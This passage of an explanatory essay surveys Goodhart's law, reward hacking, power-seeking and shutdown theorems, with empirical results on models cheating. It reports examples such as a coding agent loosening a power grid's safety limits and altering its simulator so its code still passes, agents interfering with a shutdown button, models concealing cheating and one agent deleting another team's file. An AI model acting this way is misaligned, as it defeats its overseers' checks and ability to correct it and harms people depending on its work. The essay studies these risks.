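That limit holds whenever the error is independent of true utility. An option worth g passes the cut-off t when its error is at least t − g, so better options need less error and are at least as likely to pass as worse ones. The options that pass therefore cannot be worse on average than the options as a whole.

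Let w(g) be the chance that an option with true utility g passes. If G is the true utility of a randomly drawn option, the average true utility after selection is E[G × w(G)] / E[w(G)]. If w never decreases as g rises, this is at least E[G], the average before selection. The same reasoning covers a machine that picks the single best score out of n options, because a better option is at least as likely to be picked as a worse one. The result holds however heavy the error's tail is, and whether or not the error is biased.

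Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that average true utility can return to this minimum, its starting value, as the cut-off rises. This happens if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and true utility has a sufficiently thinner tail. They call this "catastrophic", but it means only that optimisation achieved nothing, which is far milder than harm people cannot recover from.

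However, the average option may be worse than doing nothing. Most random changes to a working engine damage it, so a machine that chose changes no better than average would do net harm even if its errors were independent. When a company trains a chatbot, the natural baseline is the model it started with, and in that case the argument is reassuring.

### A penalty that heavy tails defeat

Companies usually train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the chatbot learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original, or *base*, model, with distance measured by KL divergence. If the new model produces answer x with probability P(x) and the base model with probability Q(x), the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers.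 Developers hope that a model that stays close to the base model will not exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward has a heavy tail, keeping a model close to the base model does not limit how much reward it can get. For any target reward, however high, and any nonzero limit on KL divergence from the base model, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit.

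Suppose the base model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³. A new model behaves normally 99% of the time and gives answers with rewards above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with rewards above a million once in every 100,000 times, it gains the same 15 with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would need a KL divergence of at least 112.5. If the extreme rewards come from error and true utility has a thin tail, people gain next to nothing, because the new model is almost identical to the old one.

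The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case true utility might grow too. They also proved that if the error is independent and thin-tailed, and true utility is thin-tailed but unbounded, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. On answers that a chatbot had written, the rewards looked roughly normal. A search for answers with extreme rewards found nothing worth exploiting, since giving the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Thin tails ought to mean that more optimisation keeps helping. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,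 had found that true quality eventually fell when they optimised against reward models of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors were not independent of true utility.

### When bad options have the largest errors

Dependence between the error and true utility can do damage even if the error averages zero at every level of true utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. At a high enough cut-off, nearly every option that passes is worth between −1 and 1 and has a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say that average true utility approaches 0 as the cut-off rises, but it should approach 1, because options just below 1 need the smallest errors to pass. The example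 still shows damage, because the average would have grown without limit if the error had been independent and thin-tailed.

If we move the noisy band down to options worth between −3 and −2, the average goes to −2, well below the 0 people would get from a random option. Even without a heavy tail, selection now causes a kind of harm that independent error cannot cause.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case. Their error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, but its tail is heavier where true utility is lower. As the cut-off rises, the average true utility of the options that pass it falls without limit. Comparing the mean and variance of the errors for good and bad options would not reveal this problem.

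In a related example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, options with low true utility tend to have larger errors, and true utility falls towards its minimum of zero as optimisation gets stronger. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Heavier tails are worse for people when the error is independent of true utility, but this ranking can reverse when the error depends on it.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) shows in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that net harm can arise even in a very simple setting. He imagines a model that can give only three answers to a question. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

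| Answer | Frequency | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward | Error (reward minus quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

The reward's error is larger for worse answers, and the worst one, answer 3, has the highest reward. The reward still seems trustworthy because its correlation with true quality is 0.88. A test on 50 sampled answers would miss answer 3 more than a third of the time.

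Now let a machine draw several answers and give the one with the highest reward:

| Answers drawn | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

With a few draws, the machine mostly picks answer 1 over answer 2, as people want. With 100 draws, answer 3 appears 87% of the time, and the machine picks it whenever it appears. With 19 or more draws, people would be better off with an answer picked at random. Nothing here has a heavy tail, since there are only three answers and every reward lies between 0.48 and 0.64.

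Gans's own version trains the model with a KL penalty instead of choosing among samples. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ at 0.02, average quality is 0.85. At 0.005 it drops to 0.55, and as λ approaches zero the model gives only answer 3. A strong enough penalty works in this case, but developers who can see only the reward cannot tell which λ is right.

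### Where the dependence comes from

A machine can create this kind of dependence by sacrificing things people value. In the recommender example, true utility was A + B + C + D and the proxy was A + B, so the error is −(C + D). This error grows as the machine reduces diversity (C) and well-being (D).

A recommender can also change its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one whose users come to want whatever they have already seen. They drew 100,000 recommendation rules and scored each with a measure that underestimated this effect. The measure correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8. The best rule had a true satisfaction score of 56,539, but the rule that the measure ranked highest had a true score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems.

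Manheim and Garrabrant's other three kinds of Goodhart effect describe further ways in which the link between a measure and its goal can break:

- *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Gans's third answer also fits this description. *Embedded Agency* notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply.
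- *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure without acting on the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades. Gao and colleagues suggest that if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may come to reward length, and selection will then produce longer answers that are no better.
- *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more of them.

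Regressional Goodhart, in its basic form with independent noise, cannot leave people worse off than the average option would. The other three kinds can, but they don't always. For example, altering pupils' grades teaches them nothing, but it does little harm unless someone relies on the grades. Adversarial Goodhart is the most worrying kind for capable machines, because an agent that understands the measure can deliberately give high scores to options that are bad for people. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments because their models were too weak to attempt it, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

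### What "harmful" means in this literature

Much of the apparent disagreement about Goodhart's law comes from comparing outcomes with different baselines. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart harmful, they mean that true utility falls as selection increases, and in their independent cases it falls from a peak towards the starting average. Definitions of *reward hacking* can be ambiguous in the same way. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), Skalse and others define it as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy strictly decreases expected performance under the true reward. That definition could cover both the fall from 0.92 to 0.51 in the power-law example and the fall from 0.74 to 0.47 in Gans's, though people end up below where they started only in Gans's example.

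Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Human preferences are complex, so the error can grow in many directions that the proxy does not constrain, and they think the error is unlikely to have a thinner tail than true utility. Nobody can check this, because measuring the error would require a description of true utility, which developers lack. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

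Heavy tails alone do not support the most alarming part of this argument, that true utility may fall without limit. If the errors were independent, the machine's choices would be no worse than the average option. Maier and colleagues supply the missing premise when they say that optimisation will trade large losses in whatever the proxy omits for small gains in the score. This premise is about what a machine can take from people, and statistics on the size of errors cannot establish it.

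## When a wrong objective leads to catastrophe

Most flawed objectives lead only to disappointing results. When users complain about a recommender that maximises revenue, for example, its designers adjust the objective and the damage stops. A disaster requires a machine that takes a great deal from people before anyone can correct it. Two arguments suggest that a sufficiently capable machine with a wrong objective would do this by default. The first is that an objective must include a great deal of information about people before it is safe to pursue with great skill. The second is that nearly any fixed objective gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

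### A useless machine and an arbitrary goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the machine reached them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But leaving the method open is also dangerous, because the machine may find one that no designer would have accepted.

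In their example, an electricity company gives a coding agent the software that runs its grid. The agent scores well if there are few power cuts and its code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises its score but also increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could rewrite the objective to forbid this trick, but it could never list all possible tricks in advance.

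Marklund and colleagues compare such a machine with two others. The first knows nothing about the world or people, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network. It is useless but lacks the skill to do much damage, so people keep roughly what they had. The best expected value from a machine of this kind is the *contemporary value*. The second understands the world perfectly but pursues a goal that contains no information about people, such as the highest score from a randomly wired reward model. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable to achieve that goal. The best expected value from an arbitrary goal of this kind is the *primordial value*.

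True utility here runs from −1 to 1. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is much higher. They define a catastrophe as an expected value below a threshold between the two. A catastrophe is therefore a form of net harm, whether or not people can recover from it.

### The price of a safe objective

Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain for a machine that optimises it perfectly to stay above the threshold. If people convey their preferences by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice provides at most one bit.

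Let t be the threshold and q the primordial value. Let p be the *attainability*: the chance that a capable machine aiming for one exact outcome would get it, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to get. The objective needs at least D/p bits, where

D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability t and the other with probability q. When the threshold t is 0.5 and the primordial value q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits.

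| Attainability | Minimum bits in a safe objective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 23 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10³⁰ |

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and worth 1, while the rest are worth 0. Picking out one safe outcome takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. But the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the machine can reach. If it can reach only one in ten, it goes down the objective's ranking until it finds one it can reach, which takes ten tries on average. So the designer needs to put about ten safe outcomes at the top, which takes 66 bits. The table has 23 bits instead because a threshold of 0.5 lets the machine fail half the time.

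This case uses q = 0.01. The general theorem instead uses the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of what people get, which is 0.06 here. D is then about 1.1 bits, so the general theorem guarantees a little less than half of each figure in the table.

### Testing the bound

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information. 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph, but their own estimate for the coding agent is far higher. They treat an outcome as a complete record of future prompts, data and test logs, and suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. They multiply this by millions or billions of alternatives, because any one exact record is very unlikely to be attainable.

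This estimate assumes that picking out a safe outcome takes as many bits as describing it. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, 6.6 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its description. Picking one out would take a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. That is conceivable, because most possible strings of log data are gibberish. But then a short rule that excluded gibberish would rule out most of the outcomes that aren't safe, and the theorem doesn't allow for such rules.

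It doesn't, because it assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from the same probability distribution. Under this assumption, learning that people like one future for the grid gives no information about whether they like another that differs only in one household's meter reading on one afternoon.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group are equally good, the machine starts with the correct grouping, and only the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps the designer, because if the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a group is no easier to reach than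 any one of its members.

That argument fails when outcomes differ in ways that people don't care about and the machine can't control. Suppose a machine can settle everything about the future except how 100 coins land. Any exact future has a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so Theorem 1 gives a minimum of 3 × 10³⁰ bits. If nobody cares about the coins, all 2¹⁰⁰ futures that differ only in the tosses belong in one group. The machine can reach that group with certainty, so the minimum drops to 2.3 bits. A real designer would still have to describe the groups to the machine, which Theorem 2 assumes somebody has already done. The bound therefore depends on how far people's preferences sort futures into broad groups that a machine can reach reliably, and nobody has measured this.

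The theorems also assume that people's preferences are independent of what a machine can bring about. Today they aren't, because people have made bad outcomes harder to reach with fuses, locks and laws. If 90% of the outcomes a machine can reach are safe, even an arbitrary goal yields 0.9 on average, well above a threshold of 0.5. But a sufficiently capable machine could get round many of these protections, so the assumption becomes more realistic as capability rises.

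Finally, the theorems assume that the machine knows its environment and chooses the best possible policy. They don't show how close to perfect it has to be before it becomes dangerous. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitably constrained machine can do better than an ignorant one.

### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

These results do not apply to an objective that scores actions rather than outcomes. Developers use such an objective when they train a system to imitate people. The system scores well if it does what a person would have done in the same situation, whatever happens next. As it gets better at this task, it copies people more faithfully. Searching for a strange future would not raise its score, because the objective does not score futures. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *deontological*, after the moral theories that judge acts by rules instead of results.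 The drawback is that a perfect imitator of human doctors could cure only what human doctors can cure.

Russell thinks a good imitator of people would pick up goals of its own, so imitation does not remove every danger. But any resulting harm would come from those goals, and these theorems would apply only if the imitator then pursued the goals as a capable optimiser of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that modern industrial methods of AI development produce. They also concede that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, and that a frozen system does not explicitly optimise an outcome objective while people use it. They leave for future work whether such a system still behaves as though it were optimising one.

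### Resources for almost any goal

Marklund and colleagues assume that a capable machine with an arbitrary goal is bad for people, and their story of the rearranged world only illustrates this assumption. A machine whose sole goal is to compute more digits of pi does not aim to harm anyone. To expect harm from it, we need a reason why very different goals would all lead to the same conflict with people.

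The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources unless somebody deliberately counteracts these tendencies. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, applies ordinary economics to the use of resources. A rational system shifts energy, matter and computing time to wherever an extra unit adds most to expected utility, until an extra unit is worth the same everywhere. If its utility depends only on digits of pi, it places no value on a hospital's use of electricity and would gain by diverting that electricity to computing digits.

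The hospital is in danger only if three further conditions hold: more electricity keeps raising the machine's score, the machine gains more from the electricity than it loses by taking it, and the objective gives no weight to the patients. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means are useful for so many goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

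### Counting the goals that favour survival

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose to stay in the better of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of nine can expect 9/10.

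Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose such an agent can end up in any one of ten states and stay there, and one of the ten is shutdown. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these states, one tenth give shutdown the highest reward. In the rest, the best policy avoids shutdown. This holds for any ten different rewards, and it is the exact sense in which "most" goals favour staying on.

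In general, if one set of final states contains a copy of another, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the larger set. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, in which a ghost can kill the player. A player who dies reaches a single final screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's normal score.

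The theorem covers only optimal behaviour in environments with a finite number of states. It shows where an agent tends to end up rather than how it gets there, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power would be a detour for most goals. They also note that designers do not choose objectives by shuffling. A company that writes an objective for a cleaning robot tries to reward clean floors, and it may succeed in rewarding the robot for shutting down when asked. The theorem is also about an agent's power over its environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

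### Useful to have, costly to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many projects, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. It would likewise be irrational for a machine whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible to stop and build up an industrial base, since that would delay the delivery.

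To see how much of Bostrom's thesis survives, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random. In any single choice between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either. With more acts or a series of choices, he finds three biases:

- towards acts that leave less to chance
- towards keeping her present desires, in many simple decisions
- towards choices that leave more choices for later

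The last of these resembles Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose Sia, whose desires are random, can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others on later days. She waits unless today's prize is her favourite of the ten, so she waits nine times out of ten. But Gallow shows that this bias need not favour survival. In another example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Roulette offers more possible choices later, so she is more likely to choose it.

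The two analyses also describe the agent's options differently. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states of the environment, while Gallow favours a fuller description in which an agent may also care about what it does along the way. A machine devoted to calculating digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to attack humanity, and he thinks we shouldn't rule this out by assumption. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

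Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, rejects even that one. It argues that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that abandons a goal does not violate this requirement, because it no longer has that goal. This argument about what rationality requires is less reassuring about a machine that ranks every plan by its present objective, because such a machine will give a low score to any plan that makes it pursue something else.

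Random goals are a strange assumption for a machine that a company has trained for a particular job. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and Gallow grants the assumption only for the sake of argument. For a particular machine, it is simpler to ask whether it would score higher on its own objective by staying on. We don't need statistics about random goals to conclude that Russell's robot has to stay on to fetch the coffee.

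### Agents that interfere with the off button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can be shut down with a button. The theorems don't assume that the agent's goal is random, or even wrong.

The First Theorem covers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it or try to cause them to press it. The agent must meet six conditions:

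- *Option Set Independence*: its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what will follow at the next step and judges its actions by those predictions.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it does not mind interfering with the button as such.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: it does not care if probability moves between prospects that it ranks equally.
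- *Transitivity*: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

If an agent that meets these conditions can interfere without giving anything up, it will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and try to get it pressed if it prefers to shut down. For example, suppose an agent will discover 10 more facts if it stays on and none if it shuts down, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it will discover 7 more facts on average. If it can cut the chance to 5% by interfering, it will discover 9.5 on average.

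An agent with no preference either way would not interfere with the button. The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely lack a preference. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or ranks them as equal. Suppose the agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short life or in a long one, and within each length it prefers more facts to fewer. If it ranks a short life with 3 facts equal to a long life with 3 facts, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to the short life with 3. It can rank at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long life as equal. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, so it has a reason to interfere with the button.

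Interference normally takes time and energy, and the Third Theorem covers this case. Thornley again assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. He also assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same achievements at each step and the same time of shutdown, and that it is at least slightly patient, meaning willing in some cases to accept less now for more later. An agent that cares only about discovering facts, and would rather discover 101 at the next step than 50 now, will give up the 50 to prevent shutdown and discover the 101. A more patient agent will give up more to prevent shutdown.

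Patience and the ability to tell better results from worse ones help make an agent useful, so its readiness to resist shutdown grows with this kind of capability. Thornley looked for a condition that developers could break without making the agent useless or leaving it resistant to shutdown, and found no clear candidate. Developers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they trained against, or its dislike might give way when the stakes were high enough. Thornley is exploring agents that violate Completeness. A machine that is uncertain about what people want can avoid the problem in another way, because it may prefer shutdown whenever a person chooses to press the button.

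Resistance to shutdown may also make a loss permanent, which the definition of catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues does not require. Wiener's factory owner could have stopped production if he had understood the danger in time. If a machine can prevent people from stopping it, understanding the danger no longer helps them.

### How strong the incentive is

An agent can have a reason to interfere with a button without having a reason to overthrow humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. To predict catastrophe, we would have to show that an agent cares so little about the consequences that it would disempower humanity to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with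 countries, which may seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they care somewhat about people elsewhere.

The weight an objective must give human welfare to protect people depends on how much the machine could gain by harming them. Suppose a machine could add 5 units to its main goal by taking control, but this would reduce human welfare by 100 units. If its objective counts each unit of human welfare as w units, it will refuse when 100w is more than 5, so any weight above 0.05 protects people. If greater capability raises the gain to 50 units, the weight has to exceed 0.5. With no weight on human welfare, the machine would hold back only if taking control used too many resources or was too likely to fail.

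In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) also finds some truth in the claim that power helps with a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much. We often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its ultimate goals. For example, a shipyard gives a lot of power to an agent that wants ships and very little to one that wants proofs. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. There is therefore a stronger case for expecting extremely capable machines to seek power than for expecting it of machines with only a few options.

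## What has been observed in trained systems

The cleanest way to test how better optimisation of a flawed objective affects people is to keep the objective fixed, make the machine more capable and measure what people get. Two groups of researchers did this in 2022. Most later evidence comes from commercial language models, whose developers improve the model and correct its objective at the same time, so a change in behaviour could come from either.

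### Nine wrong rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: cars on a motorway, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the video game *Riverraid*. They defined a true reward for each task and nine wrong rewards across the four tasks, then trained each agent on a wrong reward and scored its behaviour by the true one. They made the agents more capable mainly by making the neural networks that controlled them 100 to 10,000 times larger.

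| Simulation | What was wrong with the reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No fall |
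| COVID-19 | No weight on political cost | Sudden fall |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Video game | A penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Fall, but not a sudden one |

The sudden falls came at particular network sizes, where agents switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, cars had to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road instead of merging. The many cars on the motorway then kept their speed, which raised the average speed, but the average journey took much longer because of the stopped car. The larger networks could find a strategy with a higher score and a worse result, like plan C in the example of three plans.

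Larger networks did harm in one of the four cases where the reward gave the right things the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing or only part of the right one. We would expect this pattern from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on omitted attributes, but researchers built all nine cases by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how often real objectives go wrong.

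Whether two of the five cases count as harmful also depends on what we include in true utility. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. The loss was political, because the public might resent restrictions before it saw any sign of infection. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because their true reward is the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 units of insulin. A patient willing to pay more for safety would consider the larger network an improvement.

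Other ways of raising capability gave different results. In the video game, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. In a traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the wrong reward stayed roughly constant. This differs from the trade the theory describes, in which the agent's score rises at people's expense.

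Checking the wrong rewards against the true ones would have given a designer little warning, because in most cases the two were strongly and positively correlated, even in trained agents that exploited the difference. The experiments compare larger agents with smaller ones, so they establish overshoot but don't show whether people would have been better off with no agent at all.

### A reward model in place of people

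In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges because human judgements are expensive. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a chatbot to score highly on a small reward model and measured how its gold score changed.

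They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by *best-of-n* selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. On the first curve, R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. On the second, R returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Beyond these points, the gold model would score the optimised chatbot's answers below the original chatbot's.

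If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the best of 10 answers would gain 0.90, the best of 100 would gain 1.18, and the best of about 1,400 would gain the maximum, 1.25. With 60,000 answers the gain would fall to 1.16, and it would reach zero only at about 200 billion. With these values, best-of-n selection would overshoot mildly in practice and never get near net harm. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from the original chatbot, because each training step starts from the model produced by the last.

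Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for 60,000. They also tested versions of the chatbot with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although one might expect the larger chatbot to exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score, which measures how far the chatbot exploits the reward model, was also almost the same.

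This result counts against a simple reading of Russell's first claim. More optimisation eventually lowered the gold score, but using a larger model did not make it fall sooner. Pan and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because their larger networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones could not. The comparison included only two sizes of chatbot, so it is weak evidence.

The same kind of curve also appears when developers train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to this kind of training, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, so greater capacity again reduced one kind of exploitation.

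The newest version of the experiment measures how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of answers, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The square root of log M rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well.

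They also proved that, in a simple model with normally distributed rewards, the gain can never exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, σ the spread of gold rewards and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in step with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In the model itself, though, a larger K need not hurt anyone. The proxy in their proof is the expected gold reward given the data, and the gain it guarantees levels off instead of falling. For the gold score to fall, the reward model has to be wrong about answers in a way that an honest average over the possibilities would not be.

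None of these experiments measured people's welfare. Gao and colleagues point out that a gold model leaves out another source of error, the gap between the answers people choose and the ones they really want.

### Cheating by successive models

Companies now train language models as agents on tasks that a program can check, for instance by running tests on the agent's code. An agent can pass the check by doing the task or by cheating, for example by finding the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests of the model, compares successive Claude models. Anthropic had an earlier model read samples of training episodes and flag those in which cheating had earned a reward. On a large family of coding tasks, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for every model tested from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5,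 and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Models attempted to cheat far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks that recent models shared, and Mythos 5.1 again had the lowest rate. Models also became more truthful about their work. The share of episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

Outside testers report a much wider range:

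- In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks with no recorded exploits, and GPT-4o completed 79.5% with an exploit rate of 0.9%. The highest rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
- Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.
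- Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating.
- The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

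Comparing cheating rates from different tests is risky. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes 21 games in which researchers planted loopholes, and a model's cheating rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Still, nothing here suggests that the most capable models cheat most, and some of them have the lowest rates.

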